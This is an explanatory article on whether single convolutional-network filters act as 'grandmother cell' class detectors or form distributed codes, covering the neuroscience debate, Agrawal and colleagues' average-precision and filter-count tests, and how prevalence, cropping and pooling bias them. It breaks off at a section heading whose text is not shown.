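# Grandmother-cell filters and distributed codes in convolutional networks: what single-filter detector tests can show

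## What are grandmother cells, distributed codes and convolutional filters?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to recognize what a picture shows. It passes the picture through a series of layers, each made up of many small pattern-matchers called filters. After several layers, the picture has been reduced to a few hundred filter responses, which the network uses to choose a label such as "cat" or "bus". Researchers disagree about how these responses encode the label. Some have argued that single filters detect whole classes of object, so that one filter responds only to cats. Neuroscientists call a nerve cell of that kind a grandmother cell. Others hold that the network identifies a cat only from the joint response of many filters, which is called a distributed code.

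Much of the evidence comes from two tests. In one, researchers treat each filter as a cat detector and score how well it separates pictures of cats from other pictures. In the other, they train a simple classifier on the responses of many filters and count how many filters it needs. To judge either test, readers need some idea of what a filter computes and what counts as a grandmother cell. Neuroscientists had argued over that definition for decades before anyone looked for such a cell in a convolutional network.

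### How a convolutional layer works

AlexNet is a convenient example of a convolutional network. It has five convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers, then an output layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and made a breakthrough in image recognition with it in 2012. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for grandmother cells in a copy of AlexNet.

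A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products. For example, a filter three pixels wide and three high might have the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row. Over a patch with dark pixels (value 0) on the left and bright pixels (value 1) on the right, each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. The total is 0 over an evenly gray patch, because the products cancel, and −3 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. So this filter measures how closely a patch resembles a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

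The network then slides the same filter across the whole picture and records the result at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map. Before passing the map on, the network replaces every negative number by zero, a step called rectification (the component that does it is a "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). For one filter the whole computation is

a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)),

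where x is the input, w the weights, b a constant that training also adjusts, and the sum runs over the positions (u, v) inside the filter and over the input channels c. In the first layer the channels are the three colors. In later layers they are the activation maps of the layer below, so a filter in the second layer matches arrangements of first-layer responses, and filters further up can respond to quite complicated shapes.

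After some of the layers, AlexNet also applies max pooling, which divides a map into small neighborhoods and keeps only the largest response in each. This shrinks the map and discards some detail about where the pattern was. By the fifth convolutional layer, conv-5, a picture of 227 by 227 pixels has become 256 maps, one per filter, each 6 by 6. Agrawal and colleagues found that about 28% of the numbers in these maps were above zero. For their search, they pooled once more over the whole 6-by-6 grid, which leaves one number per filter, the strength of its best match anywhere in the picture.

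The fully connected layers have no maps. Each neuron in them has a separate weight for every number in the layer below, so it draws on the entire picture at once. "Unit" means either one of these neurons or a filter in a convolutional layer. The last layer is the output layer, which has 1,000 units in the ImageNet version, one for each class. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts all the weights in the network so that the output unit for the correct class gives the highest value.

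Finding a unit for school buses in the output layer is therefore not a discovery, because the engineers put it there. When Agrawal and colleagues adapted the network to new pictures, they replaced the output layer with one that had as many units as the new task required. The dispute is about the hidden layers. No one assigns a meaning to a conv-5 filter, and training could in principle produce 256 class detectors or 256 filters for patterns that mean little individually.

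### Gnostic neurons, grandmothers and Jennifer Aniston

The idea that a single cell could represent a complex thing predates the term "grandmother cell", which came from a joke. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) recounts that in 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic neurons", single cells that respond to complex stimuli such as faces, hands or objects. Konorski was extrapolating from the work of Hubel and Wiesel, who had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles and had proposed that each stage of visual processing combines the results of the stage before. He reasoned that if the hierarchy went on far enough, it should end in cells for whole percepts. The same reasoning applies to AlexNet, with layers in place of stages.

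The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a lecture at MIT. As Barwich (2019) retells it in *The Value of Failure in Science*, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by cutting out the brain cells that encode his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. Barwich dates the lecture to 1969, while Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, gives 1967. The later date is more plausible because Roth's novel came out in 1969. In the version in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the surgeon destroys several thousand cells, one by one, so the original story did not contain the caricature of one cell per concept that critics have found easy to refute.

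In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow gave the grandmother-cell idea a more sober form. One of the five "dogmas" he proposed for the study of perception was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Neuroscientists now call this a sparse code, in which only a few units respond to any one input, but usually more than one.

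The best-known recordings come from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The study involved eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. In a morning session, the researchers showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made some cell respond. Later they showed three to eight views of each subject that had produced a response. They recorded from 993 units, some of which were single neurons and some small groups of neurons that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average a responsive unit reacted to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different views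 of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures in the session. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming to have found grandmother cells. First, eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Second, half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of what a person might see. Third, if each cell stood for one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to find the right pictures in so short a time. Thorpe, in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, also finds the hit rate too high to fit easily with one cell per thing, although he is sympathetic to highly selective cells and suggests that localized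 and distributed coding may coexist in the cortex.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reopened the debate over grandmother cells with *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), and the exchange that followed was largely about definitions. Bowers defined a grandmother cell as one that codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else. It may respond weakly to similar things, and the thing counts as identified when the response passes a threshold. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that this confuses what a cell responds to with where the brain stores its knowledge, and that recordings of activity do not settle where knowledge is stored. They also questioned what counts as "one thing". No one, they argued, has a cell for a particular slice of toast, eaten once, and a cell for toast in general would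 lose distinctions that sometimes matter. They added that no one could prove a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things, so an experiment can at most estimate how sparse the responses are. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's reply, *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), focused on the measurement of sparseness. Bowers answered that the theory covers only familiar categories that a person can identify, and years later complained in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that critics were still refuting a view no one had held. His answer addresses the objection about toast but not the problem of testing a cell on everything.

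Some of these difficulties are smaller in an image classifier. The data set fixes the list of classes, which leaves less room to argue over what "one thing" is, and a researcher can show the network as many pictures as the data set holds. Agrawal and colleagues could therefore define a grandmother-cell filter for cats strictly, as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. Bowers's definition tolerates a weak response to dogs, but the two are close in practice, since both require a level of response that cats exceed and other things do not.

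### Units per class and classes per unit

In the textbook definition of a distributed code, which Plaut and McClelland quote from a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and "each computing element is involved in representing many different entities". The first part concerns how many units it takes to identify a class, and the second concerns how many classes one unit helps represent. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other, though authors often write as if it did, and a small example shows why.

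Suppose a network has to tell cats, dogs, cars and buses apart, each shown from either the front or the side. The table gives three possible codes, where 1 means a unit responds and 0 means it doesn't.

| Picture | One-hot code (4 units) | Sparse code (8 units) | Dense code (2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, front | 1000 | 10000000 | 00 |
| Cat, side | 1000 | 01000000 | 00 |
| Dog, front | 0100 | 00100000 | 01 |
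| Dog, side | 0100 | 00010000 | 01 |
| Car, front | 0010 | 00001000 | 10 |
| Car, side | 0010 | 00000100 | 10 |
| Bus, front | 0001 | 00000010 | 11 |
| Bus, side | 0001 | 00000001 | 11 |
| **Units needed to identify a class** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Classes served by one unit** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the one-hot code, every class has its own unit, and both answers are one. The output layer of AlexNet works this way, and this is what people usually mean by a local code. In the dense code, both answers are two. The left-hand unit responds to both cars and buses, so its response alone is not enough to distinguish them, and a cat is represented only by neither unit responding.

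In the sparse code, each unit responds to only one class, and whenever the first unit fires, the picture shows a cat. But that unit misses every cat seen from the side, so recognizing cats in general takes two units. Researchers would therefore group this code with the dense one if they counted only the units needed per class, but with the one-hot code if they looked only at what each unit responds to.

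Real responses are graded, which complicates the count. A unit that gives 3 for cats, 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else responds to two classes, but a threshold of 2 is enough to identify cats from that unit alone. Bowers has this kind of unit in mind. Redundancy also complicates the count. Plaut and McClelland point out that most theories of local coding assume several redundant units for each thing, so a cat might activate ten units, any one of which is enough to recognize it. The number of units that respond to a cat is then a poor guide to the number needed to recognize it.

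Plaut and McClelland report a later estimate by Quian Quiroga's group, from human recordings, that a familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe. This is a sparse code, but the region has roughly a billion neurons, so each thing activates about two million of them. The same group concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different things. Plaut and McClelland therefore propose measuring sparsity separately from perplexity, the degree to which the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. A unit that responds to dogs and buses has higher perplexity than one that responds to six breeds of dog, even though it responds to fewer classes.

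They also point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. In an early model of reading that McClelland built with Rumelhart, one layer has a unit for each letter in each position. That layer is local for letters and distributed for words. Similarly, a filter that responded to wheels would be a detector for wheels and one part of a distributed code for cars.

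AlexNet's conv-5 layer has 256 filters, so it cannot have a separate filter for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the network learned. A dense code could represent all 1,000 classes with just ten units that are either on or off, because those units can form 1,024 patterns. But conv-5 has more than enough filters for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, the smaller collection of photographs that Agrawal and colleagues used to look for grandmother-cell filters. A few of the ImageNet classes could also have their own filters.

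### The cat neuron

Interest in grandmother cells spread to artificial vision largely because of a network described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). Inspired by neuroscience, the researchers wanted to know whether a "grandmother neuron" for faces could arise in a network trained without labels. They trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct its input from sparse internal responses, using single frames from 10 million YouTube videos and running 1,000 machines for three days. Each unit took input from a small region of the layer below, as a convolutional filter does, but the network was not convolutional because units at different positions did not share weights.

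They tested every neuron as a classifier. For faces, they assembled 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them of faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each neuron and kept the best result. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. They repeated the search for human bodies and cat faces, and the best neuron for cat faces reached 74.8%.

That figure should be compared with 64.8%, the accuracy of a rule that always answers "no", since about 65% of the test pictures showed no cat. The cat neuron removes a little more than a quarter of that rule's mistakes and still misclassifies about one picture in four. Luck in picking the best of very many neurons on the test pictures themselves explains only a small part of the gain, because in a control by Le and colleagues the best neuron in the same network before training reached 66.0%. The best of 100,000 image patches used as templates scored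 between 67% and 68%. Training had clearly produced a unit with some preference for cats, but it falls well short of detecting all cats and nothing else.

Pictures made a stronger impression than percentages. Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that excited the face neuron most, along with an artificial image optimized to excite it as much as possible. Other groups soon published similar displays for convolutional networks, and Agrawal and colleagues wrote that this work suggested such networks "might consist mainly of 'grandmother' cells". They also saw why the inference was weak. Even if the ten pictures that excite a filter most all show cats, we don't know how it responds to other cats. For the face neuron, 48 pictures amount to less than 0.4% of the faces in the test set. The top pictures also reveal little about what else the unit responds to somewhat less strongly. Bowers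 counts highly selective units in artificial networks among the evidence that grandmother cells are plausible, so the two fields have influenced each other.

### Reading a network unit by unit

If a hidden layer used something like the one-hot code, a person could find out once what each filter stands for, and from then on tell what the network had recognized by seeing which filters responded. One could also remove a class by removing its unit, as Lettvin's surgeon did. Neither would work in the dense code. The label "car" on the left-hand unit would be wrong whenever the image showed a bus, and deleting the unit would leave the network unable to tell cars from cats or buses from dogs. To understand such a layer, one has to look at combinations of filters, and 256 filters already form 32,640 pairs.

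The number of classes per unit affects the risk of false alarms, and the number of units per class affects the risk of misses. If the supposed cat filter also responds to unrelated things (researchers now call such a unit polysemantic), a strong response is weak evidence of a cat. If several units share a class, the lack of a response from one of them does not rule the class out. In the sparse code above, someone watching only the first unit would never raise a false alarm about a cat but would miss half the cats.

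## How does average precision test whether one filter detects a class?

A test of a supposed cat filter has to count both false alarms and misses over many pictures. Agrawal and colleagues did this for all 256 filters of conv-5. For each filter, they ranked thousands of pictured objects by how strongly the filter responded and scored the ranking with average precision (AP), which is high only if nearly all the cats rank above nearly everything else.

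Before AlexNet, vision researchers mostly described pictures in one of two ways. Some collected large numbers of small local descriptors, none of which could identify an object by itself. Others searched for larger patches to use as templates, each of which would match most members of a class and little else. Agrawal and colleagues saw the local descriptors as a distributed code and the search for patches as a search for grandmother cells, and they wanted to know, for practical reasons, which of the two conv-5 resembled.

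### Why the strongest responses are not enough

Agrawal and colleagues objected that showing only the pictures that excite a filter most leaves out how it responds to the other cats. For example, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, reports that the test half of the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection has 12,032 labeled objects, of which 358 are cats.

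Suppose a filter's ten strongest responses all come from cats. Those ten are less than 3% of the cats. If the other 348 come next in the ranking, the filter is a perfect cat detector and its AP is 1. If they come last, behind all 11,674 objects that are not cats, its AP is about 0.04. A display of the top ten would look the same in both cases.

To describe the whole ranking, one sets a threshold and treats every response above it as a report of a cat. Some of these reports are right (true positives, TP) and some are wrong (false positives, FP). The cats below the threshold are false negatives (FN). Then

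precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of the filter's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the cats that it finds. With the threshold just below the tenth-highest response, the filter in the example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/358, or about 0.03. Lowering the threshold can only increase recall, but it usually lowers precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the top ten pictures determine only its far left end.

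In these terms, Agrawal and colleagues' strict definition of a grandmother-cell filter requires high recall and high precision at the same time, so such a filter should have a high AP.

### Average precision in a small example

AP condenses the precision-recall curve into one number. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives the plain version of the formula. If there are R cats, and the i-th cat in the ranking has rank nᵢ, then

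AP = (1/R) · Σ i/nᵢ, with i running from 1 to R.

The fraction i/nᵢ is the precision at the i-th cat in the list, so AP is the average of the precision over all the cats. For example, a filter's responses might rank ten cropped pictures so that the three cats among them are in places 1, 3 and 7.

| Rank | Crop | Cats so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **cat** | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
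| 2 | dog | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | **cat** | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | car | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | dog | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | bus | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | **cat** | 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 8 | car | 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | bus | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | car | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/7)/3 = 0.70. This is less impressive than it looks, because ten crops in random order with three cats among them score 0.45 on average by Bestgen's method. The prevalence, which is the share of items that belong to the class, is 0.30 here. Researchers often assume that it equals the random score, but Bestgen shows that it is only an approximation, and a poor one for short lists. The difference shrinks as the list grows, and in Bestgen's calculations it is below 0.01 for lists of 600 items or more. A random ranking of the thousands of objects in PASCAL VOC therefore scores about the prevalence.

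An AP of 1 means every cat ranks above everything else, so some threshold separates the cats perfectly. But AP depends only on the order of the responses. A filter that gave 3.01 for every cat and 3.00 for everything else would also score 1, even though its responses to the two are almost equal. A perfect AP is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a grandmother cell in the strict sense, which fires strongly on cats and on nothing else.

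AP also ranks images only from the strongest response to the weakest. If a filter were silent for cats and active for everything else, its AP for cats would be about as low as possible, even though its silence would identify cats perfectly.

The PASCAL benchmark of 2007 used a slightly different version of AP. Instead of averaging over the cats, it averages over eleven evenly spaced levels of recall:

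AP₁₁ = (1/11) · Σ p*(r), for r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1,

where p*(r) is the highest precision the ranking achieves at any recall of r or more. Everingham and colleagues took this maximum to smooth out small wiggles in the curve. In the example, p* is 1 at the four levels up to 0.3, 2/3 at the next three, and 3/7 at the last four. The average is again 0.70.

The choice of AP version matters more for weak detectors. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports that the organizers switched to using all data points in 2010 because the eleven-point version was too crude to separate methods with low AP. Most single filters would have low AP. Agrawal and colleagues refer only to the standard AP metric, which for the 2007 benchmark was the eleven-point version.

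### The test of 2014 and its result

The test itself had four steps.

1. Agrawal and colleagues took the "ground-truth" boxes of PASCAL VOC 2007, the rectangles that human annotators had drawn around the objects. Each input to the network was therefore one boxed object, not a whole photograph.
2. For each box, they recorded one number per conv-5 filter, its max-pooled response.
3. For each filter and each of the 20 classes, they ranked the boxes by that number and computed the AP, counting boxes of the class as positives and boxes of the other 19 classes as negatives. This makes 256 × 20 = 5,120 scores for one network.
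4. For each class, they sorted the filters by AP and plotted precision-recall curves for the best five.

If a grandmother-cell filter for a class exists, it must be at or near the top of the sorted list, so it is enough to inspect the top five of the 256 curves. A little of the top filter's score is due to chance, because it is the best of 256. The researchers ran the test on two versions of AlexNet, one trained only on ImageNet and one they trained further on PASCAL. Each plot has a dashed line showing the performance of a random filter.

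Agrawal and colleagues found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, naming bicycle, person, car and cat. For most of the others, the precision of even the best filters dropped sharply at modest recall. The strongest responses came largely from the right class, but a threshold low enough to catch a fair share of the class also let in many other objects. Agrawal and colleagues did not set a minimum AP for a grandmother-cell filter, so the list of classes depends on how they read the curves.

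A low AP is harder to interpret than a high one, because misses and false alarms both reduce it. Suppose we test two filters on the 12,032 objects. The first responds to every cat seen from the side, which is half the cats, and to nothing else. Its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and then drops sharply. If the remaining cats are scattered at random through the rest of the ranking, the plain formula gives an AP of about 0.54. The second filter responds equally to all 358 cats and all 489 dogs. Its precision stays close to 358/847, and its AP is about 0.42.

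Neither filter is a cat detector, because the first misses cats and the second raises false alarms. Everingham and colleagues, writing about recognition systems in general, noted that AP penalizes a method that finds only some members of a class, such as side views of cars, even if it finds them with high precision.

The curves are more informative than the AP because the two kinds of failure produce curves with different shapes. The steep fall that Agrawal and colleagues saw for most classes looks more like the side-view filter's curve than the cat-and-dog filter's. It would fit equally well with filters that respond to one view or part of an object and with filters that respond only somewhat more to the class than to other things, since a small preference can be enough to fill the top of a ranking with images of the class.

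### How the score depends on prevalence

Precision depends on how common the class is in the test set as well as on the filter. To see how, let N be the number of objects and p the prevalence of the class. At some threshold, let r be the recall and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of the objects outside the class that exceed the threshold. There are pN members of the class, and the filter finds prN of them. There are (1 − p)N other objects, and the filter wrongly reports (1 − p)fN of these. Dividing the correct reports by all the reports, N cancels and

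precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Recall is measured only on objects in the class, and the false-positive rate only on objects outside it, so neither depends on how common the class is. Precision does, because it counts objects from both groups. A filter with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 has a precision of 0.90 if 35% of the objects belong to the class, 0.25 if 2% do, and 0.016 if 0.1% do. In the last case, the filter produces about 62 false alarms for each correct detection, although it responds to each object the same way in all three cases.

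Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation and uses it to predict how a whole precision-recall curve will change with the class balance. He trained a simple classifier on artificial data and measured its curve on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases. From that curve alone he calculated the curve for a tenth as many positives, and it agreed well with the one he then measured. One can therefore correct for prevalence without running the network again. Williams remarks that this does not seem to be well known.

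The number of objects per class varies widely in PASCAL VOC 2007. The table uses test-set counts from Everingham and colleagues, which exclude objects that annotators judged too difficult to recognize. The last column shows the precision that the same imaginary filter, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, would have for each class.

| Class | Objects | Prevalence (about the AP of a random ranking) | Precision at r = 0.8, f = 0.05 |
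|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4,528 | 37.6% | 0.91 |
| Car | 1,201 | 10.0% | 0.64 |
| Chair | 756 | 6.3% | 0.52 |
| Cat | 358 | 3.0% | 0.33 |
| Bicycle | 337 | 2.8% | 0.32 |
| Cow | 244 | 2.0% | 0.25 |
| Dining table | 206 | 1.7% | 0.22 |

More than a third of the objects are people. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) lists almost the same share in the training half, with 4,690 people among 12,608 objects. A filter that ranked the boxes at random would therefore have an AP of about 0.38 for "person" but only 0.03 for "cat". A given precision is also much easier to reach for people. To reach a precision of 0.9 at a recall of 0.8, a person filter can respond to up to 5.4% of the objects that are not people, while a cat filter can respond to at most 0.27% of the objects that are not cats, a limit about 20 times as strict.

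These proportions depend partly on how the collection was built. Everingham and colleagues explain that they searched the photo site Flickr with keywords for each class, because pictures drawn without keywords were overwhelmingly party scenes full of people. Toward the end, they told the annotators to discard photographs that did not contain one of the rarer classes, such as sheep. If they had done this earlier, the collection would have contained fewer people, and the AP of every person filter would probably have been lower, even with the same network.

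Using the same photographs, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai pointed out in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* that AP cannot show whether people are easier to detect than cows, because there are so many more people. They therefore computed precision as if every class had the same number of objects, about 743. For one well-known detection system, this lowered the score for people from 0.410 to 0.214 and raised the score for cows from 0.214 to 0.311, so cows now scored higher than people. In their retrospective, Everingham and colleagues adopted a similar correction and concluded that "person" was a harder class than researchers may have believed. Both studies concern complete detection systems, which have to find objects in whole photographs, so their scores do not apply to single filters, but a single filter's AP also depends on how many objects the class has.

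Of the four classes that Agrawal and colleagues named, person and car are the two most common in the collection, which gave their filters an advantage. The advantage for person was very large, so that finding is weak evidence of a grandmother cell unless the curve lies far above the dashed line. The other two classes, bicycle and cat, each account for about 3% of the objects, less than the 5% that an average class would have, so a curve with high precision over a wide range of recall requires a filter that separates the class from the others. Chair is the third most common class, with more than twice as many objects as cat or bicycle, but it is not on the list. Prevalence therefore inflates some of the scores but cannot explain the whole pattern.

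Rarity does not limit the maximum AP, either. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a rare heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any prevalence. A grandmother cell that met the strict definition would therefore score 1 for cows as well as for people. Prevalence affects the scores only of filters that make mistakes, but in practice those are the scores researchers have to interpret.

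### What the cropped boxes leave out

Boxes leave out much of the background in a whole photograph. Agrawal and colleagues explained, for another experiment on the same boxes, that they wanted the responses to come from the objects and not from the backgrounds that tend to accompany them. In learning to recognize chairs, the systems that entered the 2007 competition appeared to have learned what rooms look like. Everingham and colleagues found that the photographs these systems most often mistook for pictures of chairs were indoor scenes with no chair in them.

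Cropping also limits what the test can show. A grandmother cell for cats should respond to nothing else, but the test checks only its responses to objects of 19 other classes. Trees, buildings and empty road appear only where they fall inside a box. Everingham and colleagues report that, among the photographs without bicycles, the ones that the competition systems rated most bicycle-like showed birds on branches, probably because thin branches resemble the tubes and spokes of a bicycle. A filter for thin crossing bars might make the same mistake on whole photographs. It would do much better on the boxes, because a box around a bird cuts off most of the branches, and few of the other classes have many thin bars. Its high AP for bicycles would show only that it separates them from the other 19 classes.

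A filter that had to search whole photographs would also have to process far more things that are not bicycles. Everingham and colleagues estimate that systems which scan a photograph window by window process many thousands of windows without the object for each one that contains it. The imaginary filter with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 would be nearly useless there, since its precision is only 0.016 even when one input in a thousand is a bicycle.

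The boxes can also make a filter look worse than it is. They are upright rectangles that often contain parts of other objects. About 69% of the photographs with motorbikes also contain people, many of them presumably riding, so a box labeled "motorbike" may well show a rider. If a person filter correctly responds to the rider, the test counts the response as a false alarm.

### What max pooling leaves out

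Max pooling discards 35 of the 36 responses in a filter's map, along with the position of the one it keeps. A wheel filter's maximum would be about the same for a bicycle with two visible wheels as for a car with one, although the full map might easily distinguish them. Pooling also makes false alarms more likely. If the response at each position exceeded the threshold for 1% of the non-cat images, and the positions were independent, the maximum would exceed it for 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, of those images. Neighboring positions cover overlapping parts of the image, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 1%.

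Agrawal and colleagues measured how much pooling lowers performance for the layer as a whole. They trained linear classifiers on the conv-5 responses with and without pooling and compared the mean AP over the 20 classes (mAP, here in percent). They also tried binarization, which replaces every response above zero with 1, keeping the positions of the responses but discarding their strengths.

| Input to the classifier (conv-5) | Classification of whole photographs (mAP) | Detection (mAP) |
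|---|---|---|
| All responses | 65.6 | 47.6 |
| Max pooling (strength kept, position lost) | 62.5 | 25.4 |
| Binarization (position kept, strength lost) | 60.8 | 45.7 |

Position hardly matters for deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, and pooling lowered the score by only about three points. The loss was also small on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 43.2% to 41.5%. In two earlier layers, conv-3 and conv-4, pooling improved classification by about three points. Detection requires locating the cat with a box that overlaps the true one by more than half, and pooling cut the detection score almost in half. A box that contains only the cat's head may produce the same maximum as a box around the whole animal, so the pooled responses don't help much in choosing between them.

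Agrawal and colleagues cite the small loss in classification to justify pooling in their search for grandmother cells. This is partly reasonable, since they were asking what a filter responds to and not where. But the classifiers that showed this small loss used all 256 filters at once. If pooling makes one filter's responses to bicycles and cars harder to tell apart, another filter can compensate, and the score of the whole layer barely changes. The single-filter test allows no such compensation, so pooling may have hurt some individual filters by much more than three points. A filter whose full map would identify its class could therefore have a mediocre AP.

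Binarizing the responses lowered classification performance by less than half a point in the fully connected layers, but by 4.8 points in conv-5, more than pooling did. Agrawal and colleagues called the loss negligible and concluded that the strength of a response is largely unimportant, which is fair for the fully connected layers but less so for conv-5. The binarized conv-5 classifier also still had 36 positions for each of 256 filters, so it could recognize a class from the pattern of 9,216 zeros and ones. A single pooled filter has only one value per box, and binarizing it would sort the boxes into two groups with no order inside either. Its ranking therefore depends almost entirely on response strengths, which matter much less to the layer as a whole.

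## How many filters does a linear classifier need, and what does that number mean?

The AP test scores each filter alone, although the next layer receives all 256 responses together. In a second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of conv-5 filters and counted how many filters each class needed. Most classes needed several dozen, so the researchers concluded that the code in conv-5 is mostly distributed. But the count also depends on how common the class is, how they chose the filters and how much redundancy the layer contains.

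### Training on the top k filters

The classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), one per class. A linear SVM multiplies each filter's pooled response xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products:

s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ.

A high score s means that the box probably shows the class. Training looks for the weights that minimize

½ Σ wᵢ² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − ys),

where the second sum runs over the training boxes, y is 1 for boxes of the class and −1 for all others, and C is a constant that the researcher sets. The second sum grows when boxes get a score on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. The first keeps the weights small, which is known as L2 regularization and helps the classifier cope with new pictures. Weights can be negative, so an SVM can make use of a filter that falls silent for cats, although that filter would have a very low AP on its own.

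The experiment had four steps.

1. For each class, Agrawal and colleagues trained an SVM on all 256 responses to the boxed objects and recorded its AP, the "complete performance".
2. They ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights in this SVM.
3. They took the top k filters and trained a new SVM on those alone, for 17 values of k between 1 and 256.
4. They noted the smallest k at which the AP reached 50% and 90% of the complete performance.

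The table gives results for ten of the 20 classes and medians over all 20. "Fine-tuned" refers to the network after further training on PASCAL.

| Class | 50%, ImageNet only | 50%, fine-tuned | 90%, ImageNet only | 90%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| TV monitor | 2 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
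| Chair | 5 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |
| **Median of 20 classes** | 10 | 5 | 40 | 35 |

The larger numbers are rough because the researchers tried no values between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100. An entry of 100 therefore means somewhere from 81 to 100. In the network trained only on ImageNet, nine of the 20 classes needed 45 or more filters for 90%, so the researchers' summary that most classes need around 30 to 40 is slightly low for that network.

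The two experiments agree only partly. Person and cat, two of the four classes with filters resembling grandmother cells, also need the fewest filters here. Bicycle is also one of the four, but it needs 35 filters to reach 90%, more than dog or TV monitor, which are not among them. For cats, two filters give half the performance, but reaching 90% takes 18 more. A count of 20 is therefore compatible with one or two filters providing much of the performance and the others each adding a little.

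Agrawal and colleagues repeated the count for fc-7, the last hidden layer. In the fine-tuned network, a single unit was enough for half the performance in 18 of the 20 classes, and the median for 90% of the performance was between seven and eight units. Low counts are less surprising in fc-7 than they would be in conv-5, which is further from the labels. The output layer is itself a set of linear classifiers and reads fc-7 directly, so training pushes fc-7 toward a form in which such classifiers do well.

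### Half of what?

Suppose all 256 filters together reached an AP of 0.80 for "person". A random ranking would have an AP of about 0.376 because people are so common, and that is 47% of the complete performance. The top filter would need an AP of only 0.40 to reach 50%.

A fairer measure is the share of the improvement over chance,

(AP of the subset − p) / (AP of all filters − p),

where p is the prevalence. With the same assumed 0.80, the filter that reaches "half" for people achieves 6% of the possible improvement. For cats, with a prevalence of 3%, half the complete performance is 48% of the possible improvement. The distortion is smaller at the 90% mark, which corresponds to 81% of the improvement for people and 90% for cats. The single filter for "person" is therefore the least impressive entry in the table, while the two filters each for cat and dog owe almost nothing to prevalence,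 since dogs are only 4% of the objects.

The target also depends on the AP that all 256 filters reach together. If that were only 0.40 for a difficult class, a subset would reach the 90% mark with an AP of 0.36. Two classes with the same filter count may therefore differ greatly in how well those filters recognize them.

### Why the count is only an upper limit

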